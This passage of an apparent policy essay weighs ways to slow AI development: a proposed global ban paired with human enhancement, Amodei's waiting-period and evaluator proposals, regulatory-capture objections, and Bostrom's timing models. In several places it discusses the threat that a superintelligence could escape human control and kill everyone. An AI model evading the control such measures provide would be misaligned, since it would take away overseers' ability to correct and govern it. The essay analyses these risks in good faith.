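Some people who work on enhancement accept this timescale. In the comments on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one reader describes genetic engineering of embryos as a hope "on the scale of decades". Another, who works on gene editing, reports several new ways to make it more efficient, but still thinks people working on alignment now are the most likely to solve it. That reader adds that it would be unfortunate if the world paused AI and nobody had a plan for using the time. This is a good reason to do some enhancement research now, even though it is very unlikely to overtake AI without a pause.

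### Halting AI and enhancing people

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want to create the necessary delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world do this safely.

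*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, says that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that when people today think they have solved it, this is not strong evidence that they have. Enhanced people would therefore need to be much better at recognising their own mistakes, as well as at having ideas. Researchers who hope that AI will solve alignment face a similar problem, because they would have to judge whether its solution was correct.

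Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to compete with superintelligence, and think any attempt to keep up with AI is doomed. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they call enhancement "no substitute" for halting AI research, and in their plan the halt has to come before enhancement. They also worry that AI developers might learn something useful from half-finished work on how brains store information.

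One objection to stopping or pausing AI is that governments won't agree to it. Amodei calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, thinks its benefits are very large, and believes companies can build it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a treaty covering every country would stop authoritarian states too. But governments would have to verify compliance for decades, and any country that cheated successfully might gain an enormous advantage.

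Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make matters worse. An exemption for national security could move AI work into military programmes, which have less public oversight. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is meant to prevent this, but it would need much stricter enforcement, and Bostrom fears that a powerful enforcement apparatus could make the future more totalitarian.

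The ban might also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even consistent decision-makers could keep delaying. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but an effective global ban would remove that competition.

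A ban could also end too early. If the treaty collapsed after fifteen years, the first enhanced children would still be at school, and countries might race to catch up. But these objections would matter little if Yudkowsky and Soares were right that the alternative is almost certain death, because even a treaty with a 10% chance of working would then be worth trying.

### Slowing AI without stopping it

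In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, limiting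 the pace of AI in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. A company is more likely to slow down if evaluators can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

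In late November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and host independent evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model. To slow recursive self-improvement, a company that trained a model that advances the state of the art would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one.

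Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and used part of that time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

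Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Even if the capability level he fears is six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, waiting 14 days per generation would total only twelve weeks.

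Even twelve weeks overstates the delay, because the company can carry on its research with the previous model while it waits. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/k)

The table assumes six generations, each of which makes research twice as fast.

| Waiting period per model | Total time spent waiting | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
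| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 9 months |

Under these assumptions, even the longest wait is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But the delay grows with k, so the rule would slow research most when new models were speeding it up most. It would also give evaluators time to study each model before developers used it to help build another.

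OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

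A single company can do little to slow the field. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is currently only a few months ahead.

The leading company also affects how fast others go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says it also helps good practices spread. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This seems likely to work for practices that help with recruitment and require little sacrifice,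 but less likely to work for a long delay, because rivals can gain by not copying it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect large companies from competition. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small, specialised models can't. A hypothetical $20 million audit would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million.

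Trump's former AI czar would rather leave the pace to the companies. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

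Governments could avoid much of the unfairness by exempting small companies. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and change, so an exemption would have to depend partly on what a model can do.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it has, so a firm worth $10 billion loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Another is that nobody could sue after human extinction.

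Sacks may be right that the rules would benefit Anthropic, but they could still make AI safer. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that it will accept burdens of its own. But it chose 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90, which suggests that companies won't slow down much unless their competitors have to as well.

### The case for speed

Waiting also means more people die. Bostrom noted in 2014 that people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to want faster progress, since advanced technology might save some who would otherwise die. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops this argument in detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette.

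He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

That compares launching now only with never launching. People could instead wait while safety research reduces the risk, although some of them would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

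(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk from AI falls. The table applies this formula to starting risks of 30% and 90%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk is now 30% | Best wait if the risk is now 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | None | 20 years |
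| 10% | 19% | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 5 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and less worthwhile if it is very slow. In this table, waiting for decades is justified only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

The model assumes steady progress, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would make a breakthrough after a long delay. Suppose a halt lasted 25 years and enhanced people then reduced the risk to 10%. At Bostrom's death rates, just over half of the people alive today would survive until the launch. The average remaining life expectancy of everyone alive today, including those who died waiting, would be about 690 years. Launching immediately would give them more than that if the risk today were below about 50%. So even someone who cares only about people now alive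 could prefer the halt to an immediate launch, but only if they thought AI very dangerous and trusted the halt to hold.

Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after an AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that point. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei agrees that researchers need capable models to study, but he thinks current models are already good enough, so he wants to slow down sooner.

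The conclusion changes greatly if future generations count, because a catastrophe would prevent all their lives, while a delay might only postpone them. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by more than the risk other dangers add that year. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 30% and falls by 20% a year. The best wait is then about 19 years, compared with five in the table above. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström regards the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

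Larger dangers from other sources would strengthen the case for speed. If these dangers had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait in the same example would be about nine years. *Superintelligence 27* describes one argument that they are larger than they seem. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so something may usually destroy civilisations before they spread through space. Runaway AI probably isn't the cause, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible. But life may simply begin rarely, in which case we can infer nothing about our future from the absence of visible civilisations.

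People also differ in how much they stand to lose by waiting. Someone who is old or seriously ill may have only a few years left, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch. Medical progress could reduce this conflict. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit. Anti-ageing medicine could therefore be one of the protective technologies worth speeding up.
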